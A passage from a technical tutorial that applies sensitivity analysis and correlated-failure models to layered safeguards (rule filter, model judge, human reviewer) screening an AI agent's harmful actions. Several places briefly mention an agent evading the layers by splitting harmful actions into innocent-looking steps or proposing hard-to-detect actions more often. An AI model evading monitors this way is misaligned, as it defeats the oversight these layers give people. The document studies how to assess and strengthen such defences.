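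A small version of this for the running example moves each layer from its 5th to its 95th percentile, with the other two layers at every combination of their own extremes. Moving the filter this way raises P by 0.00015 when the judge and the reviewer are both at their best, and by 0.015 when both are at their worst. The average effect is 0.0049 for both the filter and the reviewer, and 0.0075 for the judge. For each layer, the spread of the effect across combinations is about as large as its average, which clearly suggests that the layers interact. The tornado chart could not show this interaction.

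Morris screening is most useful for finding inputs that hardly matter in a large model, so that the analyst can hold them constant and study the rest more carefully. With 100 inputs and ten starting points, it needs 1,010 runs of the model, compared with 201 for a tornado chart.

### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol developed indices that divide up the *variance* of the result, the average squared distance from its mean. The *first-order index* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of one input:

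Sᵢ = V[E(Y | xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Y is the result, V is variance, and E(Y | xᵢ) is the mean of Y when input i has a known value. The *total index* also includes all the interactions in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V(Y)

The total index of input i is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except i. The analyst can safely leave an input at its median if its total index is close to zero. A low first-order index is not enough to justify this, because the input could still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

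An analyst can estimate both from one set of simulations. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, describe the standard scheme:

1. Draw two independent tables of random inputs, M and M′, each with N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of M and replace column i with the same column from M′. Call this copy Mᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.

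The tables M and Mᵢ agree on everything except input i, so half the average squared difference between their results estimates the numerator of the total index:

Tᵢ ≈ average of [f(M) − f(Mᵢ)]² / 2V(Y)

The tables M′ and Mᵢ have only input i in common, so any correlation between their results must come from that input:

Sᵢ ≈ average of f(M′) × [f(Mᵢ) − f(M)] / V(Y)

For k inputs, this takes N × (k + 2) runs. Three layers with N = 10,000 need 50,000 runs, which is trivial for a formula. A model with 100 inputs would need 102,000 runs even at N = 1,000, which is too many if each run takes an hour.

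Several other formulas estimate the total index, and their accuracy can differ a lot. Puy and colleagues tested eight formulas on randomly generated models, varying the sample size, the input distributions and how they scored the results. The formula above, published by Michiel Jansen in 1999, was among the best both for ranking inputs and for approaching the true values. More elaborate sampling doesn't seem to help, since Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* that designs with two base tables worked better than those with more.

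The running example needs no simulation because a product of lognormal inputs can be analyzed exactly. The logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The standard deviation of each logarithm is therefore σ = ln(ratio) / 1.645, where the ratio is the input's 95th percentile divided by its median. The variances, σ², are 0.178 each for the filter and the reviewer and 0.957 for the judge, for a total of 1.313. On the log scale, the judge accounts for 0.957 / 1.313, or 73%, of the variance, and the other two account for 13.5% each.

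On the raw scale, the judge's indices are

S = (e^0.957 − 1) / (e^1.313 − 1) = 0.59

T = 1 − (e^0.355 − 1) / (e^1.313 − 1) = 0.84

where 0.355 is the combined log variance of the other two layers. The results for all three layers are:

| Index | A, rule filter | B, model judge | C, human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, log scale | 0.135 | 0.73 | 0.135 |
| First-order index, raw scale | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
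| Total index, raw scale | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.22 |

On the log scale, the model is a sum and has no interactions, so the shares add up to 1. On the raw scale, the first-order indices add up to 0.73, and interactions account for the remaining 27% of the variance. The total indices add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

The judge comes first on every row only because the company knows least about it. A 10% change in any of the three miss rates changes abc by exactly 10%, which is why the layers tied on criticality. If all three had the same ratio, they would tie here too, at one third each on the log scale. A high index is therefore a reason to test the judge more thoroughly, but it is weak evidence about whether improving the judge would be a good use of money.

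### When the question is whether P exceeds a limit

Variance is a poor guide to which inputs matter if the company mainly wants to know whether P is above 0.002. In the running example, the highest 1% of draws produce 58% of the variance. In all of these draws P is above 0.014, seven times the limit, so the answer is clear. The draws that matter for the decision are close to 0.002, and they contribute almost nothing to the variance.

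Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, use the example of a river behind a dyke to explain the difference. Which inputs influence the water level is a different question from which inputs influence whether there is a flood. Methods for the flood question are called *reliability-oriented*, and there are two kinds.

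*Target* sensitivity analysis replaces the result with a variable that is 1 if P exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The analyst then calculates Sobol indices for this variable in the usual way. For the company's limit of 0.002, and for a looser limit of 0.01 that only 2.5% of the draws exceed, the target indices are:

| Target index | A, rule filter | B, model judge | C, human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
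| First-order, limit 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Total, limit 0.002 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| First-order, limit 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Total, limit 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The judge still matters most, but the filter and the reviewer matter more for the 0.002 limit than their ordinary total indices of 0.22 suggest. The share due to interactions rises from 32% at the 0.002 limit to 61% at the 0.01 limit, because P rarely exceeds 0.01 unless several miss rates are high at once. Il Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in a sum of three normally distributed inputs. For very rare failures, every input's first-order index can be close to zero, and a reader who saw only those indices might conclude that none of the inputs matter.

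*Conditional* sensitivity analysis uses only the draws that exceed the limit. In the running example, when P is above 0.002, the geometric mean of the judge's miss rate is about 0.12 instead of 0.05, and the filter's is 0.12 instead of 0.10. So in most of these draws, the judge is much worse than the company believes, while the filter is about as good as expected.

Borgonovo took a different approach in 2007 with a *moment-independent* measure, which uses the whole distribution of the result instead of its variance:

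δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the result, and f(y | xᵢ) is the density after the analyst learns input i. The integral is the area between the two curves. The measure is 0 if learning the input would never change the distribution, and it can't exceed 1. In the running example it is about 0.45 for the judge and 0.13 for each of the other inputs.

These values are the same on the raw and log scales, whereas the judge's first-order Sobol index is 0.59 on one and 0.73 on the other. This is an advantage when nobody knows which scale is right. But the values do not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a total, and the measure gives no special weight to the region around a limit. A related index compares only the probability of exceeding the limit before and after the analyst learns an input's value, though Il Idrissi and colleagues note that it is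 difficult to estimate.

### Linked estimates and Shapley effects

Sobol indices are shares of the variance only if the inputs are independent. Here, independence means that learning one miss rate would not change what the analyst believes about the others. This is separate from whether the layers miss the same actions.

Suppose that one red team, a group that attacks a system in order to test it, wrote the test cases for both the filter and the reviewer. If its cases were too easy, both miss rates are higher than the company thinks. Say that the correlation between the two errors is 0.5 on the log scale. The indices on that scale become:

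| Index | A, rule filter | B, model judge | C, human reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.18 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Shapley effect | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices add up to more than the whole variance because learning the filter's miss rate also reveals something about the reviewer's. Each index therefore includes some of the other input's uncertainty. The total indices undercount, because less of the filter's uncertainty remains once the analyst knows the reviewer's miss rate. A total index could not be lower than the same input's first-order index if the inputs were independent.

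*Shapley effects*, in the last row, avoid this. The statistician Art Owen proposed them in 2014, borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. Imagine that the analyst learns the inputs one after another. Each input gets credit for the variance that disappears when its turn comes, and its Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders:

Shᵢ = average over all orders of [val(u and i) − val(u)]

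Here, u is the set of inputs that come before i in the order, and val(u) = V[E(Y | u)] / V(Y) is the share of the variance of Y that the inputs in u explain together.

On the raw scale with independent estimates, learning the judge's miss rate removes 59% of the variance if it comes first, 71% if second and 84% if last. The judge's Shapley effect is the average of these, 0.71, and the other two layers get 0.14 each. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, whether or not the inputs are independent. Il Idrissi and colleagues extended them to limits by using the 0-or-1 variable from target analysis. For the limit of 0.002, these *target Shapley effects* are 0.64 for the judge and 0.18 for each of the others.

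The number of orders grows very quickly, from six for three inputs to more than 3.6 million for ten, so Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) sampled orders at random. They also showed that the effects stay the same if val(u) is instead the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input outside u. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) reduces the number of runs to N × (k + 1), slightly fewer than Sobol indices need. If the inputs are linked, the analyst must also be able to draw one input given the values of others, which is often harder. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe how to avoid this by using existing simulation results and treating neighbouring draws as if they shared the same value.

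*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that Shapley effects cannot separate interaction from dependence, which makes them harder to interpret. On the raw scale, the filter's effect of 0.14 is twice its first-order index, entirely because of interaction. In the red-team example, its effect of 0.18 is also higher than it would be without the link, but because of dependence. The company would want to know which cause was responsible, since in the red-team case a single new set of test cases could improve both estimates.

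An input can get a share of the credit even if it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the filter's supplier publishes a benchmark score that is correlated with the filter's miss rate. If the analyst lists the score as an input, it gets some of the credit that would otherwise go to the miss rate. This is reasonable if the analyst wants to know what the company could learn from the score, but misleading if the analyst wants to know what causes harmful actions to execute.

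*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with Sobol indices calculated separately with and without the effects of correlation. The Sobol approach preserves more information, but Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it hard to carry out, and readers have to interpret four numbers for each input instead of one.

### Who chose the ranges

All these rankings depend on the input ranges, which for AI safeguards often come from expert judgement. In the running example, the judge ranks first because somebody chose a ratio of 5 instead of 2. An input will look more important if the expert admits to knowing little about it than if the expert is overconfident.

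An input without a range gets an index of zero. The bypass has been fixed at 0.0005 throughout, although stray passwords are probably harder to count than missed test cases. If the company gave the bypass a ratio of 10, it would account for about half of the variance in P, and the judge's first-order index would drop from 0.59 to 0.29.

The choice of ranges also affects whether the system passes. If the company narrows the judge's ratio from 5 to 2, the mean of P falls from 0.0024 to 0.0018, below the limit, with no new testing. Saltelli and colleagues mention claims that regulated industries tend to exaggerate uncertainty to discourage regulation. A developer that has to prove its system safe would seem to have an incentive to understate it. Saltelli and colleagues recommend *sensitivity auditing*, in which a reviewer checks, among other things, whether anyone has inflated or deflated the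 ranges to reach a desired result.

One reply to the objection is that the ranking is supposed to depend on the ranges, because its purpose is to show which gaps in knowledge matter. Saltelli and colleagues list this dependence among the properties of a good method. An analyst who wants a ranking that doesn't depend on the ranges can use importance measures, and it makes sense to report both rankings.

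The ranking may also not require precise ranges from the experts. For a product of independent lognormal inputs, the order of the indices depends only on the order of the ratios. If the other two ratios are 2, the judge ranks first whether its ratio is 3, 5 or 10. The experts therefore need to identify correctly which miss rate they know least well, but they don't need to get the width of its range right. This no longer holds once the bypass also has a range, because P is then a sum as well as a product.

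For larger models, analysts can repeat the analysis with other defensible ranges and check whether the same inputs still rank highest. If the judge ranks first under every set of ranges that the experts would accept, the company can act on the ranking. If the bypass ranks first under some of them, the company should investigate both.

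## What happens when layers fail together

The simulations so far varied every miss rate, but each draw still multiplied the three rates together, which assumes that the layers fail independently. If an action that gets past the rule filter is also more likely than usual to get past the model judge, the product understates the chance that an action gets past all three layers, even if the company knows each miss rate exactly.

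### The joint miss rate of two layers

Let X be 1 when A misses an action and 0 when A stops it, and let Y be the same for B. The joint miss rate is the mean of XY. The covariance of X and Y is that mean minus p₁p₂, the product of the two miss rates. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, usually written φ (phi) for variables of this kind. Rearranged, this becomes

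P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For A and B the square root is 0.0654, so a φ of 0.3 gives a joint miss probability of 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.0654 = 0.0246, about five times the independent value. The judge then misses about 25% of the harmful actions that get past the filter, rather than 5%. If the reviewer stays independent of both, P rises from 0.0015 to 0.0054.

Even a φ of 0.04, which would count as negligible in most fields, is enough to raise P to the company's limit of 0.002. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of model judges but only 0.014 between a rule layer and a judge.

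The correlation term increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. If two layers each miss one action in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same action one time in a million. A φ of 0.1 raises that to about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If each layer instead misses one action in ten, the same φ slightly less than doubles the joint miss rate.

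A correlated layer can still be worth having. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. With a φ of 0.3, adding the judge to the filter still cuts the combined miss rate from 0.1 to 0.0246, so the company would be wrong only about the size of the benefit.

The miss rates also limit φ. Both layers cannot miss more often than the better one does alone, so the joint miss is at most p₁, if p₁ is the smaller rate. Putting p₁ on the left of the formula and solving for φ gives

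φ(max) = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

The maximum φ for A and B is √(0.05 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.95)) = 0.69. φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Comparing φ between pairs of layers can therefore be misleading, and Yang also reports the ratio of φ to its maximum. The joint miss rate cannot be negative, so φ for A and B cannot go below −0.08.

The formula is exact when both layers evaluate the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that layers in a real system usually run in sequence, and that a layer that rewrites or adds to the prompt changes the next layer's input. In that case, the φ measured in a side-by-side test might not apply to the assembled system.

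### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

With three layers, φ is no longer enough to determine how often all of them miss the same action. Even if tests show that every pair among A, B and C is independent, the probability that all three miss the same action could be anywhere from 0 to 0.005, because the pairwise results do not show how often C misses the actions that A and B both miss. Full independence among the three would give a probability of 0.001.

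An analyst who knows the miss rates and nothing about dependence can use the *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because the layers cannot all miss more often than the best layer does. The lower bound is above 0 only if the miss rates are so high that all the layers must sometimes miss together, which for three layers means the rates sum to more than 2. The rates for A, B and C sum to 0.35, so the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 0.05. If the bypass is independent of the layers, P lies between 0.0005 and 0.0505, and the upper end is 34 times the base result.

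| What the analyst knows or assumes | Joint miss of A, B and C | P |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers are independent | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| φ = 0.3 for A and B, C independent of both | 0.0049 | 0.0054 |
| Every pair is independent, nothing about all three | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0005 to 0.0055 |
| φ = 0.3 for A and B, nothing about C | 0 to 0.0246 | 0.0005 to 0.0251 |
| Miss rates only | 0 to 0.05 | 0.0005 to 0.0505 |

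In the worst case, shown in the last row, the filter and the reviewer stop nothing that the judge misses. Halving the reviewer's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1 would not reduce this upper bound, although it would halve the joint miss rate under independence. Testing A and B together once would halve the upper bound if the measured φ were 0.3.

The bounds are often too wide to be conclusive. The company's limit of 0.002 falls inside the last three ranges, so the miss rates alone cannot show whether the system passes. But the bounds still show how much the safety claim depends on the independence assumption. If the analyst assumes that dependence can only make a joint miss more likely, the lower end of the last range rises to the base figure of 0.0015, which becomes the best case.

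*Probability bounds analysis* extends this to uncertain miss rates. The analyst describes each input with an interval or a *probability box*, which is a pair of curves that encloses every distribution the evidence allows. The calculation then finds the lowest and highest results these inputs permit. At each gate, the analyst can assume that the inputs are independent, assume a known correlation, or make no assumption about how they depend on each other.

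The ranges from the Monte Carlo example can serve as hard limits in a probability bounds analysis: 0.05 to 0.2 for the filter, 0.01 to 0.25 for the judge and 0.1 to 0.4 for the reviewer. Under independence, P lies between 0.00055 and 0.0205. With no assumption about dependence, it lies between 0.0005 and 0.20, which raises the upper limit about tenfold. Unlike a Monte Carlo simulation, probability bounds analysis does not indicate which values inside the range are likely.

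### Why separately built layers miss the same actions

Failures can be dependent even when there is no contact between the layers or between the people who built them. The standard explanation comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Later authors call this the *difficulty function*. Two programs drawn at random from the population fail independently on any one input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

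P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The two failures are independent overall only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They compared this to tossing two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under some conditions and 0.6 under others, and the two sets of conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

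Eckhardt and Lee made up a plausible difficulty distribution to show how much this can matter. On 99% of inputs, no program in the population failed. At most a tenth of the programs failed on any one input, and the average failure rate was 0.0002. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under Eckhardt and Lee's distribution, it took 17 programs to get the rate that low. Any two of these programs have a φ of only about 0.03, yet they fail together more than 100 times as often as they would if they were independent.

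The result is an average over all pairs of programs the population could produce. The two programs in any particular pair might fail on entirely different inputs, so testing one pair cannot refute the model.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) generalized the model to programs that come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

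P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

This version suits the running example better, because a rule filter and a model judge have little in common. Suppose that 10% of harmful actions are hard to recognize, perhaps because the agent has split them into innocent-looking steps:

| | Share of harmful actions | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard actions | 10% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.2993 |
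| Easy actions | 90% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| All actions | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0302 |

Within each group the layers are independent, so the last column of the first two rows is the product of the two layers' miss rates. The overall miss rates are still 0.1 and 0.05, but the joint miss rate is 0.0302 instead of the 0.005 expected if the layers were independent overall, which corresponds to a φ of 0.39. With an independent reviewer, P becomes 0.0065. Hard actions account for 99% of the joint misses.

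The reviewer would probably struggle with the same actions. If C misses 0.65 of the hard actions and 0.15 of the easy ones, its overall miss rate is still 0.2, but P rises to 0.020, ten times the company's limit. This happens even though all three layers have the same overall miss rates as in the base calculation.

One remedy, if the analyst can tell hard actions from easy ones, is to split the event tree by difficulty at the start and use separate miss rates on each branch. Multiplying the rates is valid again within each branch. With an independent reviewer, P is 0.060 for a hard action and 0.0006 for an easy one. The split also shows how the result changes with the mix of hard and easy actions. If the agent learns to propose hard actions twice as often, the filter's miss rate rises from 0.10 to 0.17 and the judge's from 0.05 to 0.09, but the rate at which both miss doubles to 0.060.

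In practice, nobody knows the whole difficulty function. In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini study what an analyst can conclude from knowing only part of the function. For example, suppose the company knows only that the filter misses at most 73% of any kind of harmful action, and that the two layers are independent within each kind. The joint miss is then at most 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.0365, which is below the Fréchet bound of 0.05.

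### Forcing the layers to differ

A covariance can be negative, and then the layers do better together than independent ones would. This happens when the actions that one layer finds hard are easy for the other. Suppose the company rebuilds the judge around the filter's blind spots, so that it misses only 0.01 of the hard actions but 0.054 of the easy ones. Its overall miss rate is still 0.05. The joint miss falls to

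0.1 × 0.73 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0022

which is less than half the independent value, with a φ of −0.04. With an independent reviewer, P drops to 0.0009, below the base figure of 0.0015. No separate test of the judge would show the improvement.

*Forced diversity* means requiring such differences instead of hoping that separate teams will produce them. Littlewood and Miller treated a development method as a series of decisions and showed that different decisions are likely to lead to different failures. For some systems that need only one working version, as the layers here do, they also found the best way to distribute the differences among versions. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) lists the model's conditions for fewer common failures: the design choices must be logically unrelated, the common failures under each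 choice must have different causes, and no choice should be clearly better than the others.

These conditions are hard to verify before the system is built. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes diversity in the development process, the finished product and the failures. Only diversity in the failures reduces the chance that the layers miss together, and differences in process or product only make diverse failures more likely. A company could buy its filter and its judge from different suppliers, and the same disguise could still get past both.

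Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Boeing reasoned that separating the teams would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

There is still little evidence that forced diversity works. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes experiments on it as scarce, especially with large numbers of programs. A company should therefore demonstrate negative correlation in a joint test before taking credit for it in a safety case.

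### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment.

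Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. That gap is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

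Some pairs were as dependent as their failure rates allowed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Their φ is 0.59, the maximum for those two failure rates.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson's preferred explanations included that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They did not blame the specification.

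Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, sharply criticized the experiment. They objected that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited their own experiment with six programming languages, in which identical faults were rare.

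Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier experiments. Their average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in one of the critics' studies, although some of that difference may come from harder test cases. They added that the six-language experiment had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. In their own programs, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code often caused failures on the same input. A later NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

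Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, because counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail at the same time. However, they limited their conclusion to one small problem and accepted that the result might not extend to others. They also didn't claim that redundancy was useless. Majority votes among three of their programs failed at an average rate of about 0.00004, some 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.000001.

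Later work makes it less likely that better separation alone would solve the problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI agents using different models, surrounding software and programming languages. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but the experiments differ too much to show that AI agents are more diverse than students.

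In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that the most demanding applications require such high reliability that no experiment can establish that failures are independent. They also argue that arguments from judgement are too weak to justify assuming it.

### When dependence lowers the risk

Positive dependence raises the probability of an AND gate's output, because every layer has to miss. It lowers the probability of an OR gate's output, because one failure is enough and failures that coincide are spread over fewer occasions. For two events,

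P(at least one) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both)

so the correlation term that increases the joint probability comes off the total here.

As Yang notes, false alarms add up across layers, because any one layer can block a harmless action, whereas a harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions and the judge 4%. If the layers are independent, together they block 5.9% of harmless actions. If their false alarms are correlated with a φ of 0.3, the figure is 5.1%, and if the judge blocks every harmless action that the filter blocks, it is 4%. Two similar layers therefore cause fewer false alarms together than two different ones, so a redundant judge could look like a good addition to anyone who measures only disruption to users.

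The size of the effect also differs. A φ of 0.3 multiplied the joint miss of A and B by five but changes the false-alarm rate by only about a seventh, so independence is a much safer assumption for OR gates. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a design for AI agents in which three guarantees must all hold, so any one failure defeats it. They multiply conditional probabilities instead of assuming independence, and note that the Fréchet lower bound is already informative when each probability is high. For example, if each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, the probability that all three hold is between 0.97 and 0.99, and independence would give 0.9703.

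A single system can contain both effects. In the alternative wiring from the first section, the judge only flags suspicious actions and the reviewer decides about the flagged ones, so an action that gets past the filter executes if either the judge or the reviewer fails. A φ of 0.3 between those two lowers P from 0.0245 to 0.0219. But if hard actions are hard for all three layers, at the rates given earlier, P rises to 0.063. An action must also get past the filter to execute, and the filter's dependence on the other two layers raises P more than the dependence between the judge and the reviewer lowers it.

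Majority voting can reduce errors or increase them. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any input that more than half the population of voters gets wrong. If each judge in a panel misses 60% of some kind of action, a majority of three misses 65% of them and a majority of nine misses 73%.

Measured results do not always follow these rules, because real layers can interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a stack of seven safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60% from testing each safeguard separately. Positive dependence should have made the measured rate lower than an estimate that assumes independence. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the prompt before it reaches others, so the later safeguards' false-alarm rates differ from those measured in isolation.

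## Models of common causes and shared uncertainty

The correlation φ describes only two layers at a time, and a fault tree has no input for it. Reliability engineers usually model dependence as an extra event or a changed miss rate, which they can vary like any other input.

### The beta factor

The *beta factor* model divides each layer's misses into two parts. A share β comes from a common cause that makes every layer miss at once. The remaining misses are the layer's own and are independent of the other layers. For n identical layers with miss rate p,

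P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Three identical layers, each with a miss rate of 0.1, can stand in for the non-identical layers A, B and C of the running example because both sets have a joint miss of 0.001 under independence. With a β of 0.1, the joint miss is 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, almost eleven times the independent value, and P rises to 0.0112.

The common cause accounts for 93% of this joint miss rate. A fourth identical layer would lower the rate only from 0.0107 to 0.0101, whereas it would lower the rate tenfold if the layers were independent. Yang proposes expressing a joint miss rate as the number of independent layers that would produce it. By this measure, the three layers are equivalent to 1.97 independent layers, and adding more of the same kind can never bring the total above 2.

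In the fault tree, the common cause is a new basic event that feeds the top OR gate directly, like the bypass. It forms a minimal cut set on its own, so improving one layer does little to reduce it. Halving one layer's own misses, from 0.09 to 0.045, lowers the joint miss by 3%, while halving β lowers it by 45%.

When layers have different miss rates, one option is to define β as a fraction of the lowest rate, because the common cause cannot occur more often than the best layer misses. In the running example, a β of 0.1 makes the probability of the common cause 0.005 and P 0.0063.

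The analyst also has to decide which layers the common cause affects. If it affects the judge and the reviewer but not the filter, P is only 0.0019, just under the company's limit of 0.002. Nuclear analysts usually group components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC acknowledges that uncertainty about these groups can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. For AI layers, a shared base model or a shared set of test cases would be an obvious reason to group two layers together.

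### Causes that affect only some layers

A single β implies that the common cause always defeats the whole group. In practice, a disguise might fool the judge and the reviewer but still trigger a rule in the filter. The *multiple Greek letter* model allows for this by adding a parameter for each further layer. Here β is the share of a layer's misses whose cause also affects at least one other layer, and γ is the share of those shared misses whose cause affects a third layer too. For three identical layers,

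P(cause shared by all three) = βγp

P(cause shared by one particular pair) = ½β(1 − γ)p

With a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, the probability of a miss is 0.005 from a cause that all three layers share and 0.0025 from a cause that only a given pair shares. The probability that all three layers miss is then 0.0064. Causes common to all three contribute 0.005 of this. Cases in which a pair shares a cause and the third layer misses independently contribute 0.0007, and three independent misses contribute another 0.0007. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta factor model.

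The *alpha factor* model starts from counts of failure events. Each α is the share of events in which exactly k of the m components failed:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose a log contains 100 events, of which 95 involved one layer, three involved two layers and two involved all three layers. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The 100 events include 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 individual misses, and six of these, or 5.6%, came from the events that involved all three layers. If each layer has a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of a shared cause that makes all three layers miss is 0.0056, and the overall probability that all three miss is 0.0071.

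Counting joint failures works well for pumps, because two unrelated pump failures rarely coincide and almost every double failure has a shared cause. It works less well for layers that each miss one action in ten. If three such layers were fully independent, then of the actions missed by at least one layer, 10% would be missed by exactly two and 0.4% by all three. An analyst who treated all these joint misses as common-cause failures would find dependence where none exists, so the analyst needs to subtract the expected coincidences or investigate the cause of each joint miss.

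### Where nuclear analysts get their parameters

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants for the NRC. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that analysts begin with a prior distribution based on broad experience and update it with recent failures. They repeat this every five years, using a moving 15-year window of data.

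For a pair of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the estimated α₂ is 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. The value is 0.035 for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, and 0.015 for design errors. Alpha factors also vary with the type of component. Before the update with recent data, the averages for strainers are two to three times higher than the generic ones, while those for pumps are 40–70% lower. A value borrowed from the wrong type of equipment could therefore be wrong by a large factor, and no type in the database resembles a model judge.

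This database recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues expect the decline to make the parameters increasingly difficult to estimate.

They also describe two problems with digital control systems. Redundant copies of software can fail together, and the laboratory is still studying whether operating records can provide parameters for modelling such failures. A single digital fault can also disable several other pieces of equipment. Ma and colleagues recommend modelling that kind of dependence explicitly. The same advice would apply if the judge and the reviewer both read from one logging service. The analyst knows about the connection, so a failure of the service should have its own event in the tree instead of being included in β.

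### A reviewer who relies on the judge

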